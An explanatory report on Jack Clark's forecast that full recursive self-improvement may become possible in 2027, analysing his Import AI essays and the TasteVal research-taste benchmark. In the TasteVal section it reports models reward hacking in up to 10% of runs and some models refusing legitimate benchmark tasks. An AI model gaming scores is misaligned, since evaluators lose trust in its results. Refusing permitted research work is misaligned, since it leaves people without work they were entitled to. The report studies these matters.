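# Press and expert reactions to Jack Clark's prediction, based on TasteVal, of self-improving AI in 2027

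## Recursive self-improvement and Clark's forecast of May 2026

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. On 12 October 2026, he wrote in *Import AI 476* that he now thought it "more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027" (Clark, 2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI. Clark cited TasteVal, a new benchmark of how well models design and interpret experiments. Newspapers and websites in several countries reported his statement because a leader of one of the companies that might build self-improving AI had just moved his own forecast earlier.

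Clark's new prediction moved up the date he had given in a forecast published five months earlier. The meaning of both forecasts depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement, and people in the field define it quite differently.

### What the term covers

Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that AI systems develop their own, more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, defines it by a single step, in which an AI system is "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". "Recursive" means that the successor can do the same in turn. The improvement would not continue far unless the successor was also better than its parent at building models.

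A much weaker usage covers any AI that speeds up human researchers. Such AI already exists, so on this usage there is nothing left to forecast. Favaro and Clark report that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they add that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, likewise said that self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon". Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), rejects this usage, arguing that faster developers do not yet amount to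 genuine recursive self-improvement because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a partial example of AI doing research without humans. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

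Building a better successor requires still more. The system has to choose the data and design, complete an expensive training run, and judge whether the result is an improvement. An AI could automate much of research and still be unable to do this, for instance because it cannot tell which of its own results to trust. Favaro and Clark treat automated research and AI that builds its own successors as different futures. In the first, machines do most of the work of AI development while people set the directions and judge the results. In the second, AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power. As of June, they thought the world was probably heading for the first, and that the second could plausibly follow.

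### The forecast and its wording

In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) gave his main probability twice, in slightly different terms. Near the top he wrote of a "likely chance (60%+)" that "no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028, which he explained as a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end he gave a figure of "~60%" for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". He was more reluctant about 2027: "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." He did not expect it in 2026.

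Both versions are about what a system is able to do. A company could own a system that meets the description and never let it carry out a full training run, and outsiders would then struggle to tell that the milestone had been reached. "Train" is also narrower than "build", since a model might train a successor that people had designed. Neither version states how much better the successor must be. Clark described a more demanding test to Axios that week, saying it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 one could tell a system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so "completely autonomously". ForkLog's *Anthropic co-founder forecasts ‘self-developing AI’ by 2028* reported the forecast less precisely, saying such systems might reach "the market", although the newsletter contains no forecast about products on sale.

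Clark's numbers are less dramatic than a headline with "2028" in it suggests. If they are cumulative, which is the natural reading, they give a 30% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027, about 30% in 2028, and about 40% later or never. In May, then, Clark considered 2028 at most slightly more likely than 2027, and only if the plus sign in "60%+" is taken seriously. He wrote that if AI research had not been automated by the end of 2028, this would reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people would have to invent the way past it.

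Clark also made a smaller prediction that reports mostly left out. He expected some model to train its successor end to end within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept well below the frontier. He thought this might be harder with frontier models because they cost far more and take many people working extremely hard to build.

### The argument from benchmarks

Clark argued mostly from public test results. He granted that every benchmark has flaws, but based his case on their shared trend. On SWE-Bench, where a model must fix real problems reported in open-source software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in the spring of 2026. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the length of task that a model could complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. On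 CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the top score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. In Anthropic's own test, where a model must speed up the training code of a small language model, the average speedup grew from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026; a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Models did less well on PostTrainBench, where they must further train small, freely available language models. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had made. Clark concluded that AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but that it was "not yet clear" how much of AI research it could automate. He added that investors were putting enormous sums into companies whose stated goal was to find out.

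Of these five tests, PostTrainBench is the closest to the forecast event and gave the weakest result. It is the only one in which a model tries to make another language model more capable, and AI got about half as far as people had, on models much smaller than those at the frontier. Clark could fairly reply that the other benchmarks once showed similarly weak results. A more serious problem is that a human fixed the task and the scoring beforehand in all five, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can decide what is worth working on. Favaro and Clark conceded this a month later. "Large performance gaps persist", they wrote, when Claude has to exercise judgement in choosing goals, and they said this judgement is what separates present AI from a system that could design its own successor.

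### How much creativity AI research needs

Clark asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but that it might not need to in order to improve itself. By his account, the field advances mainly by taking a system that works, enlarging part of it, seeing what breaks, finding an engineering fix and enlarging it again. Much of the remaining work is running variations on existing experiments, and a machine can choose which settings to vary. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design underlying today's language models), appear only occasionally. Even fairly uncreative systems could therefore improve themselves, he wrote, though more slowly than systems with novel insights.

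Clark looked for signs of creativity in mathematics and found little evidence of it. A team of mathematicians had used a system based on Google's Gemini model to work on about 700 of the problems Paul Erdős left behind. It produced 13 solutions, and the team considered one of them interesting. Other mathematicians had published a proof they found with a lot of help from Gemini. Clark allowed that mathematics and computer science might just be unusually well suited to AI. He also counted it against his own view that people still cite Move 37, a startling move AlphaGo played in a game of Go in 2016, as the great example of machine insight, and that nothing more impressive had replaced it in ten years.

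At the end of the essay, Clark returns to creativity as his reason for not expecting the event in 2027. He wrote that AI research has "some requirement for creativity and heterodox insights", and that AI had not yet shown this "in a transformative and major way". He called creativity a "key variable" only in October, when he looked back on the May essay. If most progress comes from methodical work that machines already do well, it is not obvious why a shortage of creativity should delay the date at all. The two passages are consistent if creativity mainly affects speed, so that more creative systems would get there sooner. On that reading, evidence of growing creativity should move the date, and the strength of the May forecast depends a good deal on how long the shortage lasts.

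Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whose objections appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, thought that models would take over the work of junior research scientists but would not supply "research taste and creativity" or build a coherent long-term research agenda. In *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, the blogger hashcollision put the chance of self-improvement without humans in Clark's period below 10%, but thought it possible by 2036.

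Favaro and Clark responded to this kind of doubt in June. They suggested that research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Their one measurement used 129 moments from real working sessions at Anthropic when a researcher had set off on an unproductive detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. By the Claude judge's assessment, then, models could often improve on a researcher's mistakes by the spring but seldom on good judgement.

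### Newsletter author and company founder

Clark reported on data centres and computing for The Register and Bloomberg before leaving journalism in 2016 to work at OpenAI, and he co-founded Anthropic a few years later. He says on his website that 70,000 people read Import AI each week. He is Anthropic's "head of public benefit" and runs the Anthropic Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. His wealth comes from Anthropic shares, and FutureSearch estimates it at about $23 billion after the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, five weeks after the October forecast. The founders cannot sell their shares for a year and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

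A forecast that AI will soon build AI makes a company like Anthropic look more valuable and more necessary. Axios, reporting on the institute's research agenda in the week of the May forecast, called it "also a positioning play" for a firm whose brand is responsibility. When the June essay appeared, the Chinese financial journalist 龙 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* that critics thought Anthropic was playing up the risks so that regulators would hold back its competitors, especially open-source developers. Supporters in the same report thought the warnings sincere. Anthropic had already told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Clark stood by a similar forecast in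 September 2025, and explains why its author was sceptical.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, commented on an interview that Clark had given to Politico. He wrote that he tends to ignore talk this full of hype about the future, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made a partial exception for Clark because he thinks Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*, is so good. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described himself as "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and also as an agent behind it, and said that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

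Clark's interest in the outcome matters least for the benchmark results in the May forecast, because most of them are public and the essay includes several that count against his prediction. It matters more for the 52-fold speedup, since readers have to rely on Anthropic for that figure. It matters most for the step from the scores to his 60% estimate, because he gives no calculation for it.

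## What the TasteVal benchmark measured

The benchmark that Clark cited came from outside Anthropic. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing AI models need, compared with human experts, to make progress on a research problem by experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn, who work at P-Zero Research, posted the paper on 5 October 2026, a week before Clark's newsletter. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving funded the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who forecast AI progress with a mathematical model in which research taste matters a great deal, helped with the design. Herbie Bradley, who had doubted that models would supply research taste, gave feedback on a draft.

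Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. In TasteVal they set the problem themselves, so they test only how well a model designs and interprets experiments, which this report calls experimental research taste. A coding agent carries out the model's idea, and the score depends on how well the result performs. Favaro and Clark had instead relied on a Claude judge. In *TASTE*, a benchmark with nearly the same name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) scored models on how often they agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals was better. The models did worse than human researchers.

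### The eight tasks

According to the P-Zero summary that Clark quoted, the eight tasks cover choosing training data, training and adapting language models, modelling people's preferences, and making models robust to adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and have not released them, since a model trained on them could do well from memory. Before accepting a task, they had AI agents attempt it and checked the results for faults. A person then tried to cheat the scoring, and then to solve the task honestly. Jaffe and Sherburn revised or dropped the tasks that failed these checks.

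The paper includes one full example. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (a token is a word or part of a word) and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The text includes news articles, forum threads, cookie notices, spam and nearly empty pages. The model's design and the training program are the same for everyone, apart from a few settings such as the learning rate. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting unseen text, with each language counted equally.

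The equal weighting makes it hard to decide how much of each language to include, because the pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A participant who gives every language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, has to repeat the whole Zulu collection between four and five times. It might be better to repeat it less and use the space for a language with more clean text, or to discard most of the Zulu pages and repeat the good ones even more often. Participants may use existing AI models to rank the documents, but they may not translate anything or add AI-written text. Theory alone is unlikely to settle what works best, so a participant has to choose which options to test, and the budget covers only a limited number of experiments.

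### How a run works

The model under test plays the "Researcher". It reads the task and can search the web, but it is not allowed to write or run experiment code. Instead, it sends a written description of an experiment to a coding agent, the "Coder", which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the Researcher starts with a run without filtering. It asks the Coder to give the nine languages equal shares, use whole documents in their original order, and repeat the small collections until they fill their shares. The Researcher can then compare later selections with this run.

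Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviews the description before the Coder sees it. It rejects descriptions that are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and descriptions that tell the Coder how to write the code. If the description passes, the Coder writes the program, trains the model on a single H100 chip and scores it on two sets of unseen text, a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score and can use it to choose between attempts, but it never sees the test score, which decides its result.

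The Coder then reports what happened, including the validation score and the training curves. It is not allowed to explain the result or suggest what to try next, because the Researcher would then get credit for the Coder's judgement. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the report and sends it back if it contains advice or test scores. The Researcher reads the report and proposes its next experiment.

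Only one experiment can run at a time. The loop continues until the Researcher has used 40 H100 hours or 120 hours have passed. Time counts towards the 40 hours only while the chip is working, so the Researcher can think for a long time between experiments without using them up. The H100 hours almost always ran out first, and only about 1.3% of the model runs reached the 120-hour limit. The Researcher's score is the test score of the attempt it names as its official submission, or of the attempt with the best validation score if it names none. Jaffe and Sherburn disqualify attempts that break the task's rules. They found reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, in none of the runs by Opus 5.5 and in at most 10% of the runs by any model.

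### Why a separate agent writes the code

Jaffe and Sherburn split the roles so that differences in score would reflect the choice of experiments. If every model wrote its own code, a good idea with a bug in the code could score as badly as a poor idea. This matters most for the oldest models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, directed the same coding agent as the newest models, so its low score cannot be due to weak programming. The human experts also worked through this agent, which was not told whether a person or a model had written each description.

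The split might also hold a model back, since the Researcher never sees the code. It has to rely on the reports, the training curves and another AI agent, the "Liaison", which answers its questions about the Coder's progress and errors. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, with six runs on each of the eight tasks. It scored 0.80 on their main measure, against 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The ratio between the two scores is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) from 0.69 to 1.67. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the separate Coder worked at a lower reasoning setting. When it worked alone, Opus 4.8 carried out about three times as many training runs, checked its score about half as often, and cost $101 a run instead of $190.

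This is decent evidence that the split did not distort Opus 4.8's score by a large factor, but it is weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, which had to work through an older model. According to Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), Opus 4.8 was released on 28 May 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two weeks before the TasteVal paper. Jaffe and Sherburn think a newer Coder is one of several changes that could raise the scores substantially.

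The rejections show little sign that a Claude model benefits from having other Claude models as its Coder and reviewers. The reviewer rejected an average of 0.60 experiments per run from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.52 from Opus 5.5.

### The expert baseline

P-Zero recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. According to the account Clark quoted, they had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft Research. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, and they could not use AI to help design their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best human attempt at each task, and these eight attempts make up the expert baseline.

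This baseline uses only the best human run on each task, out of three on average, so a model that matches it has done better than a typical expert. The models' main scores, by contrast, draw on all six of their runs on a task. Still, the experts' results varied a great deal, and a fourth or fifth person might well have beaten the first three on some tasks.

The experts also had to get used to an unusual way of working, in which a reviewer could reject their proposed experiments. In the eight best human runs, the reviewer rejected 5.6 experiments on average, roughly ten times as many as from Opus 5.5. Missing details accounted for three-quarters of its rejections of human proposals. The experts learned quickly, and across all the human runs the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten H100 hours than in the first ten. A rejected proposal uses no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do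 not take the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held people back. No expert reached the 120-hour limit either.

People and models used their budgets differently. In each of the best runs, the experts proposed about 49 experiments and Opus 5.5 about 24. An expert typically changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1, another Claude model, put several training runs into a single experiment and so rarely dropped an idea halfway. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of a training run). The experts were therefore better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one, even on tasks where recent models needed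 less computing to get a good score.

### How the compute multiplier works

TasteVal's main score is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 H100 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. If the expert takes 10 hours and the model takes 40, it is 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model and the expert at the best score both reached. If the model finishes behind the expert, that is the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, for instance, has a multiplier of 0.07 because the experts needed only an estimated 7% of its computing budget to match its final score, which is just under three hours on a 40-hour budget. If the model finishes ahead, the comparison uses the expert's final score and depends on how early the model reached it.

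The multiplier therefore does not measure how far a model ends up surpassing the expert. Suppose two models both reach the expert's final score after 20 hours. One does not improve further in the remaining 20 hours, while the other keeps improving until the end. Both get a multiplier of 2 when compared directly with the expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn report the final result separately, as a performance multiplier on which a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14, so it improved on the naive solution by 14% more than the best experts did. That lead is much smaller than you might expect from its compute multiplier of 2.30, probably because progress slows down during a run. If the expert's last small gains took many hours, a model with slightly better results can pass the expert's final score long before the budget runs out.

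TasteVal uses computing time as its unit because forecasters can use it directly. If better taste lets a laboratory get the same result from half the computing, the laboratory can do as much as if it had twice the computing and no better taste, at least when its experiments have to run one after another. Forecasters can't convert a performance multiplier of 1.14 into an equivalent amount of computing in this way.

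The compute multiplier does not count a model's reasoning, though users pay for it, and more reasoning improved the results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest level, well below the expert baseline of 1, then 0.97 at the middle level and 1.29 at the highest. In a further version, the model had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary highest level and cost 53% more, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 allows for no gain.

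The figure for Opus 5.5 also involves an intermediate step. Comparing a model directly with the experts is not very informative when the model is far below or well above them, so Jaffe and Sherburn use three reference points: GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference point closest to it in release date, which for Opus 5.5 is Opus 5.0, and then convert the result to the experts' scale. For example, if a model needs half as much computing as the best runs of Opus 5.0, and those runs need 80% as much as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

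The conversion rate between two references is estimated from models close enough in ability to compare with both. It is estimated separately for each task, because it varies up to ninefold between tasks, and is assumed to be the same for low and high scores within a task. The 2.30 is therefore partly an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with people, not just a count of the hours that Opus 5.5 and the experts took.

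### The results

Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The table shows some of their results. The Opus and Fable models come from Anthropic, and the others from OpenAI.

| Participant | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
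| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it has doubled every three months since December 2025. Four models scored above 1, the expert baseline, in the ordinary set-up. Only Opus 5.5 clearly beat the baseline, because its whole interval lies above 1. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 extend below 1, so those models may have done better than the baseline or somewhat worse.

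Even for Opus 5.5, the interval is wide enough to support very different conclusions. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score, the model would need about 35 hours at a multiplier of 1.15, which is only slightly faster, about 17 hours at 2.30, and about 9 at 4.37. Quoting only the 2.30 makes the lead sound better established than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn write that they are more confident in the trend across models than in the figure for any one of them.

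The range is wide mostly because there were only eight tasks. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so another set of eight could have given a noticeably different overall figure. Because of this variation, Opus 5.5 could score 2.30 overall while being far more efficient on some tasks and less efficient on others.

The interval also doesn't account for the chance that a different group of 24 people would have set a higher or lower standard. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model runs, but they treated the experts' results as fixed. With three human runs per task and large differences between people, this uncertainty is probably not small. The lower end of the interval is only 15% above the baseline, so somewhat better experts on a few tasks could make the lead of Opus 5.5 statistically doubtful.

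The result depends little on the time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the scores as though the runs had ended sooner, and Opus 5.5's score stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit of 10 hours or more. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models if given more than 40 hours.

Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, so its 2.30 is based on the other seven. When they scored all the models and the experts on those same seven tasks, Opus 5.5 got 2.25, nearly the same. This is a fair measure of what the model can do when it agrees to work, but a laboratory that needed the eighth task done would have got nothing from the model. They excluded Fable 5.0 because it refused so often on most of the tasks.

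### What the runs cost

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run by an expert $9,123, about 32 times as much. In both cases Jaffe and Sherburn count the fees for all the AI agents involved and $2.50 for each H100 hour. For the experts they add pay at $119 an hour. Wages account for most of the difference, since the median expert worked 67 hours, or nearly $8,000 in pay, while a full 40 hours on an H100 costs only $100.

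The low price is also a reason to think the benchmark understates what models could do. For the cost of one expert's attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about thirty times and keep the attempt with the best validation score, or let it think for much longer. Jaffe and Sherburn expect models could do significantly better with the same budget as the experts. They also think the cost could fall much further. In preliminary tests, better use of prompt caching, which avoids paying full price for text a model has already processed, cut the Researcher's fees to about a fifth without affecting its performance.

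The thirtyfold saving would not apply to a project that spends most of its money on computing. If the experiments cost $1 million, replacing an expert who costs $8,000 saves less than 1% of the total. A compute multiplier of 2.30 would save far more, since the same result would take about $435,000 of computing. This assumes that the multiplier stays the same in much larger experiments, which TasteVal cannot confirm because each of its tasks runs on a single chip.

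## How Clark moved from TasteVal to 2027

TasteVal was the third of six news items in *Import AI 476*. Clark described the benchmark briefly, mostly in P-Zero's words, and then explained in one short paragraph why it mattered for recursive self-improvement. He ended that paragraph with the forecast.

### What the sentence means

The first half of Clark's sentence, "More likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027", could mean more likely than he used to think or more likely than not. The second half, "whereas before I thought it was more likely in 2028", mostly resolves the ambiguity. Clark was comparing two years and now favoured the earlier one, but he gave no new probability.

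His estimate may have changed very little. His May figures came to roughly 30% each for 2027 and 2028. If his total for the two years is still 60%, the new sentence would fit a split of 35% for 2027 and 25% for 2028, but it would also fit 50% and 10%.

The change is bigger if the comparison is read as one between expected dates. On Clark's May figures, the cumulative probability passes 50% about two-thirds of the way through 2028, if it rises evenly over the year, so a single-date forecast would have been 2028. He may have had this in mind, since he remembered 2028 as the likelier year despite having given 2027 and 2028 nearly equal chances. If the 50% date now falls in 2027, it has moved at least eight months earlier, and he puts the chance by the end of 2027 above 50%.

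Clark's wording fits each of these readings. A safe paraphrase is that he now considers 2027 a more likely year than 2028. He may also think that full RSI will probably arrive by the end of 2027, but he did not write that.

Clark wrote "full", which rules out the loosest sense of the term. He also wrote "become possible", so the October forecast, like the one in May, is about what a system can do. It could come true even if no model has built another.

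### The four premises

Clark's reasoning takes up only a few lines. Spelled out, it needs something like these premises:

1. A lack of creativity was the main thing that kept AI from building its own successor.
2. AI's results in mathematics and on TasteVal show that it is becoming creative.
3. This improvement will continue.
4. Everything else a system needs in order to build a successor is within reach.

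Clark argues only for the second. He presents the first as a reminder of what he wrote in May, and doesn't state the last two.

Clark's reminder slightly overstates his earlier point. He writes that he had "repeatedly noted" the importance of creativity, but in May he had also argued that fairly uncreative work might be enough. Still, AI's lack of creativity was his reason for doubting 2027, so it is reasonable for him to change the date when he changes his mind about AI's creativity. He dates his remark about missing creativity to "the beginning of this year", but it comes from the essay of 4 May, so his view changed over five months, not nine.

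Clark offers two kinds of evidence for the second premise, both cautiously worded. He sees a "tremendous advancement" in AI's ability to make "creative-seeming math breakthroughs", and "some signs" that AI is also getting better at AI research. The evidence had grown since May, when he had found little. Clark names no mathematical result in the item, but in a lecture five days later he mentioned AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and on the Jacobian conjecture. He said that in many cases the core insights had come from AI.

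Creativity in mathematics might not carry over to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but a training method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and testing it there is expensive. Clark's October argument therefore depends heavily on TasteVal, the only evidence he cites there that comes from AI research.

On the third premise, Clark quotes the three-month doubling time but does not project it forward. Nor does he say how much research taste a system would need to build a successor, so he gives no calculation that leads from the trend to 2027. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into other people's forecasting models, they explicitly assumed that it would continue and that the unmeasured parts of research taste would improve at the same rate. Clark's argument seems to need both assumptions too.

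The fourth premise rests on the May essay, where Clark had argued from benchmarks that AI could already do most of the engineering. He and Favaro were more guarded in the June essay they wrote for Anthropic. Their timeline of how Anthropic builds its models ends with agents building and training models themselves, a stage they dated "20XX?", and they described recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". In October, the growth in creativity was the only explanation Clark gave for what had brought this final stage closer.

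Clark's argument has large gaps as a complete case for 2027, but it is more reasonable as a revision of his earlier forecast. The 30% he gave in May already reflected his views on engineering and the pace of progress, so he only had to show that AI was becoming creative sooner than he had expected.

The more Clark raised his probability, the stronger the new evidence must be. By Bayes' rule, going from 30% to 35% requires evidence about 1.3 times as likely to appear if full RSI is coming by the end of 2027 as if it is not. Going from 30% to 50% requires a ratio of about 2.3. The summer's surprising mathematical results are plausibly strong enough for the smaller increase. To justify the larger one, Clark would have to show that these results are closely connected with the ability to build a frontier model, and he hardly discusses that connection in the October item.

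### What he passed on from the paper

Clark reported the main results accurately. He gave the 2.30 compute multiplier and the three-month doubling time, both with their confidence intervals, and mentioned the low cost and the slower growth before December 2025. He also quoted the statement that models work on "a fixed research problem", so a careful reader could tell that the models do not choose their own problems.

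A less careful reader could easily miss the word "experimental", because the headline refers to "good research taste" and Clark leaves the word out when he describes the slower growth of earlier years in his own words. He also introduces the benchmark as evidence that AI is developing what he calls "more of the creative intuitions" that scientists associate with good taste. Jaffe and Sherburn examined the novelty of the models' ideas, but separately from their main score.

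Several findings and caveats in the paper by Jaffe and Sherburn did not make it into the newsletter:

- The models' final scores show no acceleration. Relative to the experts', they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, and the faster growth since December 2025 appears only in the compute multiplier.
- None of the 540 official model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. They found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs either. The human experts' submissions contained none as well.
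- Models did worse without a clear score to aim at. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores, and the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant.
- They warn that their projections are upper bounds if skill at choosing problems improves more slowly than what TasteVal measures.
- They describe those projections as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

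Clark also left out material that would have helped his case. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model built by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also gave reasons why the benchmark might understate what models can do, such as the small budgets. So the omissions do not look like an attempt to hide the weak points, and a newsletter item has to be short. Leaving out the finding about novelty is still a serious omission, because Clark was using the benchmark as evidence of creativity.

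### The lecture in Bangkok

On 17 October, five days after the forecast, Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. The speech, which he printed in *Import AI 477* as "Inside the Event Horizon", included the line "The singularity is here".

Whether this is a much bigger claim than the forecast depends on what "singularity" means. Vernor Vinge, the writer whom Clark quoted, meant a time when intelligence greater than ours drives progress and may create still more intelligent successors. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, defined it more loosely, as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. By Clark's definition, the singularity can begin before any AI can build its successor, so the lecture does not imply that full RSI has arrived. The printed speech mentions neither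 the 2027 forecast nor TasteVal, though Clark noted that it omits some remarks he improvised. He said of AI research today only that AI "is contributing to its own development".

In the lecture, Clark supplied a step missing from the newsletter item. He argued that frontier science tests creativity, which he called one of the last frontiers of AI capability. If AI can solve scientific problems creatively, he said, we should expect that ability to carry over into many other fields, "including certainly AI research itself". He gave no separate evidence for this and seems to have regarded it as a reasonable expectation.

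Some of his examples support it better than others. He said that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many subjects, had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%, and that the best score on the FrontierMath problems had risen from 2% to 94%. He finished with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, and several of its answers were first counted as wrong because the experts had made errors in their calculations. These results show great skill and persistence, but the questions on all three tests have answers that somebody already knows or can work out. The proofs of open problems are better evidence of creativity, because those problems had no known answer.

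Most of the speech was about what governments should do. Clark urged them to build laboratories and robotic equipment so that AI's scientific ideas can be tested. He cited Anthropic's modelling, in which the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly. He also asked for restraint, saying that laboratories like Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven research and that "we could lose control of the technology" if they were careless. He thought rules would probably be necessary. The words "become possible" in his forecast matter because he was openly discussing whether laboratories should use the ability once they have it.

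### Later issues of the newsletter

Clark returned to self-improvement several times in the following weeks. In *Import AI 478* he wrote about Mirendil, a startup where one researcher, with AI's help, had built a large language model from scratch in three and a half months using less than $10 million of computing. Clark put this under the heading "What RSI looks like", although a person was in charge throughout and Mirendil wrote that it did not think it had reached fully autonomous self-improvement. The example is good evidence that AI can replace most of a team, but weaker evidence that it can replace the whole team.

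In the same issue, Clark also expects models to come close to the maximum score on ProgramBench by the end of 2027. Outsiders will find this prediction much easier to check than the one about RSI. ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a piece of software from the finished program and its documentation. Every model scored 0% when the test came out in May, and Opus 5.5 had reached 18.5% by the time the issue came out.

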